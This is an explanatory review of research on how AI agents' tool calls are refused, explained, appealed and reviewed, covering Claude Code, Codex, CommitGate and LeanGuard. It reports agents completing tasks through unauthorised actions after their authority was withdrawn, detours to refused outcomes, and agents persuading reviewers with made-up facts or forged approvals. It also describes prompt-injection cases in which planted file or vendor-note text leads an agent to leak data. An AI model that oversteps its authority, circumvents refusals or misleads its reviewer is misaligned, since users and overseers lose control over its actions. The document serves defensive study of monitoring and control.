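A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal housing department's rules, either fact is enough to bar the family. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave this case and the rules to a language model, Gemma-4-12B, and asked it to explain the refusal. The model replied that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. This explanation is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit, perhaps by giving up savings, and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

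The study is about explanations for people. An agent whose tool call breaks several rules at once could run into the same problem.

### Reasons and recourse

Arunkumar treats a rule system as a function that takes the facts of a request and returns allow or deny. A set of facts is sufficient for a refusal if the system would refuse every request that shares them. A reason is a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if any fact is removed. The family's refusal has two reasons, the assets and the home, each consisting of one fact. The two facts together are also sufficient, but they aren't a reason because either is enough alone.

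Some facts only describe what the requester is asking for. A student who can't get a federal grant might qualify for a loan, but applying for one wouldn't get the student the grant. Arunkumar calls these facts the goal and holds them fixed.

An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, with the goal and everything else left alone, would turn the refusal into an approval. If *x* is the refused request and Δ is the set of cited facts outside the goal, then

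recourse-valid ⇔ decision(y) = allow for some y that differs from x only in Δ

Trying every possible change would be slow, but the reasons give a shortcut:

recourse-valid ⇔ Δ contains at least one fact from every reason

Here each reason leaves out the goal facts. If the goal alone forces the refusal, no explanation can help and the definition doesn't apply.

The proof has two parts. If the explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons, that reason stays intact however the requester changes the cited facts, and it is sufficient for the system to refuse again. If no change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, the uncited facts must be sufficient for it, so they contain a reason from which the explanation cites nothing. So when an explanation cites at least one fact from every reason, some change to the cited facts will reverse the refusal.

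Arunkumar adds the fixed goal and the test on explanations that language models write, but doesn't present the underlying theory as new. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) had already connected the sets of facts that force a decision with the sets whose change can reverse it. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. It also notes that a fact belongs to some reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal change that reverses the decision.

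### Two rules, with and without a shared fact

Suppose an employee asks to edit a document from her own laptop. Her company refuses anyone whose security training has lapsed, and it also refuses any device it doesn't manage. Her training has lapsed, so there are two reasons:

{training lapsed} and {unmanaged device}

The two reasons for the denial have no fact in common. An explanation that cites only the training isn't recourse-valid, because renewing the training leaves the second reason in place. A useful explanation has to mention both reasons.

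A second company refuses unmanaged devices outside the office, and it refuses unmanaged devices when the account has no two-factor login. If the employee is at home and has no two-factor login, the reasons are

{unmanaged device, outside the office} and {unmanaged device, no two-factor login}

Citing either reason in full is now enough, because both include her device, and switching to a company laptop would satisfy both rules. In general, citing one reason alone gives recourse exactly when that reason shares a fact with every other reason.

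The employee could still choose the wrong fix. If she reads that she is outside the office on an unmanaged device, she might take the same laptop to the office and be refused under the other rule. Recourse validity guarantees only that some change to the cited facts would work, so it overstates how often people who follow an explanation will succeed.

### How often one reason is enough

Arunkumar tested this on simplified versions of seven real rule systems. Two are example policies for Cedar, a language for access rules. Two are for Gatekeeper, which checks requests to run programs on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together. The other three cover food assistance, federal student aid and public housing in the United States. Each version has five to ten facts, few enough for a program to check every combination and find all the reasons exactly.

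| Rule system | Refused combinations | With two or more reasons | Of these, no single reason gives recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, document sharing | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Cedar, GitHub example | 336 | 16 | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, allowed sources | 448 | 192 | 100% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged programs | 276 | 56 | 100% |
| Food assistance | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% |
| Student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% |
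| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% |

In the GitHub example, all the reasons include the same fact about the user's role, so any one of them is enough. In the other systems, when there are several reasons, a single true one is almost never enough.

The Gatekeeper rule on privileged programs shows why the goal has to stay fixed. The rule applies only to new programs, so a developer could escape every violation by turning the request into an update. If that counted as a fix, one reason would always be enough. But it doesn't help a developer who wants to start a new program, and with that goal fixed, the developer always needs more than one reason.

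The table gives every combination of facts equal weight, so it doesn't show how often real applicants have several reasons against them.

### Checking whether the explanation is true

Arunkumar drew 60 refusals from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one. Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. The default prompt included the request, the decision and the policy, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked these facts against the reasons. Arunkumar also listed the cited facts for a sample of 200 explanations, and the program reached the same verdict from both lists 95% of the time.

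One check of an explanation's correctness is whether it names a rule that caused the refusal. Arunkumar measured how well this check predicts recourse on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores followed the pattern the theorem predicts. For the small open models, the check scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on refusals with several. Among the systems with several reasons, it scored 0.78 on the GitHub example, where the reasons share a fact, and between 0.50 and 0.57 on the other six.

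Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that gave one complete, correct reason would still have left the requester with a refusal. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 79%.

Asking a language model whether an explanation is true is a poor way to find out whether it is useful. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as largely or fully correct, but their ratings predicted recourse, meaning whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, only slightly better than chance (0.56 to 0.62). When Arunkumar asked about recourse directly, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A developer who uses a model as the judge would need to test it against exact answers first.

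### Stronger models and a better question

On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models wrote recourse-valid explanations 92–99% of the time under the default prompt. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so 44–97% of the time, and those with 8 to 21 billion did so 23–70% of the time. Switching on or turning up reasoning before answering raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

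The averages hide a steep fall as the number of reasons grows.

| Reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Four open models with more reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 refusals, which on average needed changes to at least 4.5 facts. On these cases, more effort helped some frontier models more than others. Three of them started at 76%, and at high effort Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93%, GPT-6 Luna reached 88% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 78%.

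The easiest improvement was to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to name every rule or missing permission that caused the refusal. This raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Gemma-3-12B improved the most, from 23% to 84%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most five points. For the two models that Arunkumar tested with both the sentence and more reasoning, the combination worked better than either alone.

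The small models' explanations grew from 3.3 cited facts on average to 4.6, and more of those facts were irrelevant. An explanation could pass the test by citing every fact the requester can change, so Arunkumar also measured the share of cited facts that belong to some reason, and compared each model with random selections of the same number of facts. The extra sentence improved the small models' results more than adding the same number of facts at random would have.

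Short messages are part of the problem. Removing the four-sentence limit on explanations addressed to the requester raised the rate by 10 to 25 points for three small models. Asking the models to say exactly what the requester should change, still in two to four sentences, made almost no difference.

### What happened when a program followed the advice

Arunkumar also tested the advice as written. A model extracted the specific changes each explanation proposed, and a program applied them to the request and reran the rules.

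When three small models were asked what the person should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% led to an approval. Advice from recourse-valid explanations worked 59% to 64% of the time, compared with at most 2% for advice from the others. Many explanations therefore cited the right facts but gave a wrong or incomplete change, as with the employee who takes her own laptop to the office.

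Even when Arunkumar's prompts gave the same three models the smallest change that would work, their advice succeeded in only 30% to 69% of cases. Nobody has checked by hand how accurately the extracting model identified the proposed changes, so these figures are less certain than those for recourse validity.

### From applicants to agents

The main experiment had no agent that read a refusal and tried again, so applying these results to agents is an inference. Two smaller experiments in the same study come closer to that situation. One uses GlassGate, a synthetic gateway with eight rules for blocking agents' tool calls. About 36% of the combinations it blocks are blocked for more than one reason. In those cases, fixing one correct reason leaves the call blocked 70% of the time. That rate is lower than in most of the other systems because GlassGate's reasons often depend on the same facts.

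In the other, six small language models read refusals that each had several unrelated reasons, and chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave only one of the reasons, the models' choices addressed all of them in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave every reason, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. Arunkumar warns that this isn't evidence about human readers. It is more relevant to agents, which are also language models, although the models tested had no tools and only one attempt.

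Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench by type of failure, and the counts add up to 2,076 because some calls failed in more than one way. The planted gift-card charge, for example, broke both the confirmation rule and the card rule, and LeanGuard's denial named both. If it had mentioned only the missing confirmation, the agent might have asked the customer to approve a charge to the attacker's card, and then had to ask again after correcting the card.

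Some widely used engines don't report every reason for a denial. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, when several types of policy deny a request, the error message includes only one of those types. An agent managing cloud services through AWS could fix that problem and still be denied under another type of policy.

Cedar returns every prohibition that applies, but it can still hide a missing permission. Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. If no rule permits the request and at least one forbids it, the response lists only the prohibitions. Once the requester has dealt with those, Cedar refuses the request again and returns an empty list, because no rule matched. This second refusal is as uninformative as the sample denial from AWS's agent gateway.

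Suppose an engine denies a call for four reasons that depend on different facts, and reveals one reason per refusal. The agent needs four corrections and succeeds on its fifth attempt. But OpenAI's Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, and Anthropic's Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. Under either limit, the agent would stop before it received the fourth reason, even if it corrected each fault immediately. If the first refusal gave all four reasons, the agent could make every correction before its second attempt.

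The calculation doesn't describe every session in these products. Their reviewers are language models, which can raise several objections in one answer, and in Codex any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count. Another attempt also takes an agent far less time than a new housing application takes a family. But the corrections can be burdensome. An agent might cancel a booking or ask a user for approval to satisfy one rule, and then find that another rule forbids the action anyway.

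### What to compute and what to phrase

An engine with fixed rules can avoid most of this because it can work out the reasons itself. It has to keep checking after the first rule that blocks a call, and check whether any permission would apply without the prohibitions. It should keep the requested action fixed so that it doesn't offer the agent a different task as a solution.

The policy engine should also compute whether any change the agent could make would reverse the denial. Arunkumar repeated the analysis with facts such as citizenship held fixed, since applicants can't be expected to change them. Among refusals with several reasons, no other change would have helped in 45% of food assistance cases, 70% of student aid cases and 86% of public housing cases. An agent is in the same position when no confirmation or extra step can make its action acceptable. Telling the agent this at once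 would save it from correcting the other faults first.

Finding every reason may take too long under a large policy, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* points out that finding one reason takes more calls to the decision procedure than finding one minimal change that reverses the decision. When time is short, an engine could therefore look for one change that works and check it against its own rules, as LeanGuard's repair search does. A full list of reasons gives the agent more options, which helps if it can't make the one change the engine found or the user doesn't want that change.

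A language model can turn these results into readable sentences, but it shouldn't have to work them out. Without the policy text, Gemma-4-31B's rate of recourse-valid explanations fell from 97% to 58%, and on the housing cases from 100% to 15%. When Arunkumar gave three small models the complete list of computed reasons, they averaged 95%, and each had its best result with this prompt. Even so, 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations were not recourse-valid. It is safer to send the computed list along with the model's wording, as LeanGuard does with its record and hint. The engine can also check that the wording cites at least one fact from every reason.

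Arunkumar recommends that benefit agencies give every reason for a denial, or at least say that more than one applies, but notes that full disclosure in access control can also help an attacker probing the policy. An engine that withholds some reasons could still report to an honest agent that others remain, so that the agent doesn't make a laborious correction based on only one reason.

When the reviewer is itself a language model, there may be no complete set of rules to compute its reasons from. Developers can ask it to list every objection. This worked well in Arunkumar's tests, but the models in those tests were explaining decisions that fixed rules had already made. A reviewer that judges each call afresh may raise a new objection on the next attempt, even after the agent has dealt with everything on the first list.

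## What can an agent do after a refusal?

A full list of reasons for a refusal helps an agent only if it has something legitimate to do next. Codex and Claude Code let a refused agent take a materially safer alternative, ask the user, try again after a successful appeal, or stop. If it stops, it should report what it left undone.

### The instruction attached to a refusal

OpenAI says that after a refusal, Codex is instructed to find a materially safer route or ask the user, and not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, indirect execution or any other way round the policy. Anthropic said in March 2026 that Claude Code is similarly instructed to treat the boundary in good faith and not try to get around the block.

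An alternative is materially safer if it does less harm, even if its command looks similar to the refused one. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. A role that can only read billing data would be a safer alternative, but assigning the same full-control role with a different command would not.

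Sometimes the agent only has to make the refused action easier to check. Claude Code blocks a forced deletion when the target is a variable whose value isn't visible to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the block clears if the agent resubmits the command with the actual path.

None of this advice applies when the reviewer never reached a decision. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Claude Code also refuses to run an action when its server returns no verdict, but it shows a different message than it does for a denial. It can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

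Agents seem to take a safer route fairly reliably when their instructions name one. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), coding agents had to fix a bug and publish the result to a production system. In some runs, the release service withdrew its approval without notice after the agent had read it. The release instructions named a fallback, a separate staging area with its own approval. With the engine switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced this withdrawal in 12 runs. They published to staging in 11 and stopped in the other. Two weaker models rarely published anything, even when the approval remained in place.

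The models' results differed more when the agent had to work out the next step itself. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each model had 42 runs in which its authority changed but it still had a permitted way forward, such as rereading a changed record or waiting for an unfinished step. GPT-5.6 Sol found one in 30 of these runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

### Retry limits

Both products limit how often an agent can run into refusals before something else happens.

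| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
| At the limit, with a user present | Permission prompts return | The turn ends with a warning |
| At the limit, in an unattended run | The action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working | The turn ends with a warning |

Codex's second limit catches an agent whose requests are alternately refused and approved, because each approval resets the count of consecutive refusals. Claude Code's total count lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20. Users can't change either of Claude Code's limits. When the prompts return, auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action.

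Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and stops a run after repeated denials to make such attempts less likely. Anthropic calls its limits a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

A retry limit can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. At Anthropic's launch rate of 0.4% mistaken blocks, a harmless session would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 tool calls on average. Three mistaken blocks in a row would almost never happen if mistakes were independent, but they often have a common cause. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, if the settings don't list a storage service as the company's own, the classifier may refuse every upload there until someone adds it.

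The limits offer less protection when the reviewer gives inconsistent answers. If it wrongly approved a particular dangerous action 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the action would have a 27% chance of being approved within three attempts and an 88% chance within 20.

Anthropic has loosened the limit for unattended runs. In March 2026, Claude Code would end a scripted run that reached the limit, because no one was there to ask. Now it refuses the action and lets the run continue. Repeated refusals of one action no longer cause hours of other work to be lost, but the agent can also keep making requests that are refused. Codex ends the turn, which limits the number of attempts but leaves the task unfinished until someone returns.

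Claude Code checks whether anyone is there when the agent proposes to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. The terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code refuses the command, tells the agent what to do instead and lets it carry on. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

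### Overturning a refusal

In both products, an appeal usually goes to the user. A Codex user can type `/approve` to see up to ten recent denials and select one to approve. The approval allows one retry of that exact action, and Codex includes a marker showing the reviewer that the user approved it. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy bars users from overriding that kind of denial. A company can use such a policy to prevent individual employees from overriding certain denials.

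Claude Code keeps a similar list. When the user marks a denied action for retry, Claude Code sends the agent a message that it may try the call again. The user can also give approval in conversation, but the wording has to be specific. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough to approve a force push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval that does name the branch covers one action unless the user says it is a standing permission. These rules address the main weakness Anthropic found at launch, when the classifier often treated a vague remark as consent.

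Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into soft and hard denials. An exception in the settings, or a message in which the user describes the exact action, overrides a soft denial but not a hard one. The built-in hard denial covers sending data such as code or secrets outside the trusted environment, and organisations can add others.

After a hard denial, a user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The denial stops the agent and prevents the user from carelessly approving the action in conversation, but it doesn't stop a determined user. A company that wants to prohibit something in every mode needs a separate deny rule, which Claude Code checks before it consults the classifier. Soft denials are weaker than hard ones because a developer's own exception can override a soft denial that the company wrote.

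An appeal can also go to a program. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lets developers attach a script that runs after each denial and can tell the agent to retry. A company could use the script to check whether a blocked server is its own. Claude Code ignores the script's answer if auto mode's classifier produced no verdict.

There is very little evidence about how well these channels work. OpenAI monitors how often users override Auto-review, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figure, and Anthropic describes its channels without reporting results. A proper test would measure how many mistaken refusals an appeal corrects and how many correct refusals it overturns, but no such test seems to exist for either product.

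### Permissions that go out of date

A permission that was right when someone gave it may be wrong by the time the agent uses it. LeanGuard, the fixed-rule engine that Sankar and colleagues built, deals with this by storing each confirmation as a consent record. The record ties the confirmation to one action with its exact arguments, the resource it affects, the details the customer saw and the state of the company's data at that moment. If the order changes after a customer confirms an exchange, the confirmation no longer counts. The customer can also withdraw it.

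Each confirmation record can be used only once. LeanGuard marks it as used just before the tool runs, so if the connection fails halfway through a refund, the agent can't reuse the confirmation to send a second refund. But this guarantee doesn't cover how the record is created. In the experiments, a language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong confirmations.

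Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about faults of this kind, all since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, CommitGate, checks authority at the moment the action takes effect. It looks for a justification *J* that meets five conditions:

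allow ⇔ there is a J with live(J) ∧ current(J) ∧ ready(J) ∧ exact(J) ∧ eligible(J)

The approval must name this exact action and still be in force. The facts it was based on must still hold, and any steps it depends on must have finished. The agent must also still have a way to take the action.

A single justification has to meet all five conditions. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, but only for version 7. A program that checked separately for an approval in force and an approval for version 8 would find approval 3 for the first check and approval 4 for the second, and would allow the change although nobody currently approves it.

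An agent can make its own approval out of date. In one test, each of the five models proposed two changes to a ticket at once, and both changes were approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. The ordinary software still made the second change in all five cases, while CommitGate refused it.

The check has to happen in the same indivisible step as the change, since otherwise someone could withdraw the approval in between. This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. For that case, CommitGate has the first service issue a single-use reservation that expires after a time τ. If each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the second service can use the reservation no later than τ + 2ε after its issue. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so a short lifetime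 is safer.

Legitimate actions fail if the lifetime is too short. When sixteen programs changed separate tickets across two machines, 96.75% of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within 300 milliseconds.

Telling the agent that its authority has been withdrawn also helps. Santos-Grueiro changed the agent's authority partway through 36 tasks per model, with no policy engine to block unauthorised actions. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of the tasks through an unauthorised action and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0.

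A tool for looking up the current status worked less reliably, because the agent had to decide to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of its 36 runs and completed 2 tasks without authority, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 runs and completed 22 tasks without authority. Even a well-informed agent needs the final check, because someone may withdraw an approval after the agent last looked up the status.

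### What the person deciding needs to see

An action can look harmless on its own and still produce something the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The user allows that recipient and that tool, and the file's name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal that the report contains the invoice lines.

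Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
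| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth screen shows the user's original restriction, quoted, and the exact action about to run. It summarizes the combined effect in one statement, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice lines and would go to the auditor. It never includes a judgment on whether the action breaks the rules. Each claim links to the logged events that support it, and any gaps in the evidence are shown. The facts come from a separate record of what the tools did, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

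Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The last screen only rearranges those facts, and its effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the rearrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the rearrangement may have made no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens.

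People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests as the screens became more detailed, so some of the improvement may reflect people being more cautious overall. The groups were small, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a developer would normally see. That may be why even the barest screen did better than the prompts in Anthropic's tester study, where people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

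These volunteers decided first requests, so the results may not apply to appeals. Someone hearing an appeal knows that a reviewer has already refused the action, which might make them more careful. But if most refusals are mistakes, as they can be when dangerous actions are rare, most appeals will deserve to succeed, and people may get used to granting them.

Claude Code's list of denied actions shows the blocked command, and its notices name the rule. This is closer to the second screen in the study than to the third or fourth. A better appeal screen would probably add the user's original instruction, the relevant earlier steps and the full reason for the refusal.

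### Refusing an outcome

A refusal that covers only one command does little if the agent can reach the same result with another. A user who doesn't want the remote branches deleted will object whether the agent uses the shell or the server's web interface. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery advice given with a denial can lead agents to the refused result, and that removing this advice and recording refused outcomes largely prevents this.

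Codex's instruction rules out pursuing the same outcome by other means, but it relies on the agent to comply. The engine can enforce part of this rule by judging what an action does. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script would do. A fixed rule that matches only the first words of a command can miss the same operation written differently. For a firmer check, Anthropic recommends a hook that inspects the whole command.

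The engine also has to define the refused outcome carefully. If it refuses "deleting remote branches by any means", that covers deletion through the web interface but still lets the agent tidy the local copies, which is safer. Refusing "changing branches" would block the local cleanup too. If the user later approves deleting one branch, the engine has to lift the refusal for that branch alone. A timeout or a broken connection shouldn't count as a refused outcome.

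An agent can produce an unauthorised outcome through several steps that each look acceptable. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' approval screen similarly records which sources the agent used to make each file. When it blocked actions that broke the user's limits or that it couldn't assess, the number of runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

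In a separate test, the monitor caught 95% of violations that were visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. The second figure fell to 60% without the record of where files came from, and to 64% when the researchers hid some of what the tools did. With that activity hidden, blocking everything the monitor couldn't assess cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

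## Can an agent talk the reviewer into a wrong approval?

An agent that has been refused may try to persuade the reviewer to approve its request, and it could sometimes succeed. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI systems probing Codex's Auto-review for weaknesses found cases where it could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved. An agent can mislead a reviewer without being malicious. If an overeager agent mistakes a branch for its own and asks to delete it, it will describe the branch as its own, and a reviewer that takes the description as fact will approve the deletion. The risk of a wrong approval therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer reads and accepts as evidence.

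### What each reviewer reads

The classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's messages, the descriptions it attaches to its tool calls, and all tool outputs. It removes the agent's prose so that the classifier judges the action itself, because an agent can argue convincingly for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier.

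Removing tool outputs from the classifier's input protects it against prompt injection, because planted instructions usually arrive in files and web pages. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the classifier receives a command that sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned, but not the file that prompted it. The agent still reads the file, so a separate probe scans tool outputs and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

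In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic thinks a transcript without them is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the classifier. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison. The first test added messages and outputs together, so it doesn't show which of them made the classifier worse.

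This design often leaves the classifier unable to tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never named that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design protects against injection.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more to work with.

| Material | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
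| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, without its descriptions | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Tool outputs | No | Yes, shortened |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Reviewers may need to see tool outputs because these often contain facts the decision depends on, such as who owns a job. Yang and colleagues measured the benefit by giving nine models tool outputs but none of the agent's prose, a combination that neither product uses. When the request stated which targets the agent could touch, the outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. When it didn't, adding the outputs and the targets' current details barely changed the miss rate (58% before, 59% after) but reduced mistaken blocks from 25% to 16%.

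That average combines opposite effects. Without a stated limit, the extra information cut Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%. In the versions Yang and colleagues tested, Claude Code used Sonnet 5 as its classifier, which doesn't see tool outputs, and Codex used Luna as its reviewer, which does. This test gave both models the same prompt, so the result may not carry over to the products. The outputs also contained no planted instructions, so the test measures whether reading them helps a reviewer, but not the risk that led Anthropic to withhold them from its classifier.

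### Consent that doesn't cover the action

A reviewer can wrongly approve an action even when the agent does nothing to persuade it. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined at launch came from misreading the user's consent rather than overlooking danger. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to a force push, and a user who approved one action hasn't approved the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

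Misjudging what the user has authorised is a serious weakness in OpenAI's reviewer, because it can approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them sufficiently. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the requests left out a limit, and the reviewer rated 74 of 84 out-of-scope actions as authorised and approved all of them. When the researchers added the limit, it rated only 6 as authorised. Without the limit, the reviewer had treated a vague request as covering whatever the agent chose to do.

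Anthropic instructs its classifier to assume that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, also sets out what the user must name before the classifier may approve certain actions. Before the agent can publish material from a sensitive folder, the user must have named both the source and the destination. If a code change would send secrets elsewhere when it runs, the user must name that effect, not just ask the agent to commit the change. The classifier therefore checks what the user mentioned, which is easier than judging what the user probably meant. Anthropic gives no separate figures for how well the rules work.

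### Which kinds of persuasion work

The most detailed evidence on persuasion comes from customer requests, not from agents. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each model received written criteria, a sheet of verified facts and a customer's note, which the prompt labelled as the customer's own words and not a verified fact. In 130 requests, the criteria clearly required a denial because the fact sheet lacked one necessary item, such as a receipt.

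Arguments, emotional appeals, and insults combined with threats raised the rate of wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points compared with a neutral note. A made-up fact that filled the gap raised it by 5.7 to 22.1 points in the four models tested with reasoning switched off. Turning reasoning on shrank this effect in three of the models, but in the fourth, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Mini, the effect rose to 28.2 points. Seed also approved 42.1% of requests that carried a forged approval from a supervisor when reasoning was on, compared with 3.6% when it was off.

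The comparison favours made-up facts because every request lacked exactly one item, which only a factual claim could supply. But a reviewer of agents often faces a similar gap, such as having everything it needs to approve an action except proof that the user owns the target.

The same made-up fact led to more wrong approvals when it came in a reply to the model's denial than when it was in the original note. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved a request in both cases, and in a third where the fact came in the reply but the model's instructions said that everything the customer writes is unverified.

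| Model | Reasoning | In the original note | In a reply to the denial | In a reply, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 39.2% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | 19.6% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 8.6% | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 3.0% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 36.2% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
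| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 46.7% | 95.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | On | 0% | 0% | – |

The earlier denial doesn't explain the difference. A separate message also worked better than the same words inside the request when the model had acknowledged the request but not yet decided. This happened in six of the seven settings other than GPT-6.1-Sol's, and a second run reproduced it in four settings. Yao and colleagues suspected that a later message looks more up to date than the records. When they added a line saying someone had rechecked the records and found no change, a significant gap remained in only one setting.

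This is relevant to appeals because they also arrive after a decision. Polite requests to reconsider and emotional pleas succeeded at most 1.9% of the time. The danger is an appeal that adds a new claim the reviewer can't check.

Telling the reviewer that everything the customer writes is unverified worked well for three of the four model families. It worked less well if the reviewer had already promised to consider further information. In that case, DeepSeek without reasoning still approved 45.3% of the requests. The instruction also prevented some correct approvals. When the fact sheet itself confirmed the missing item, Haiku without reasoning approved 76.7% of requests with the instruction and 86.2% without it.

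GPT-6.1-Sol made no wrong approvals in any condition, but the researchers had also used it to select the cases, keeping only those that it and another model judged to be clear denials. Products often use smaller models as reviewers to save time and money. Luna, a smaller model, did much better with reasoning on. Made-up facts in the original note then raised its wrong approvals by only 1.7 points, a difference that could be chance. Yao and colleagues didn't test Luna with both reasoning and replies.

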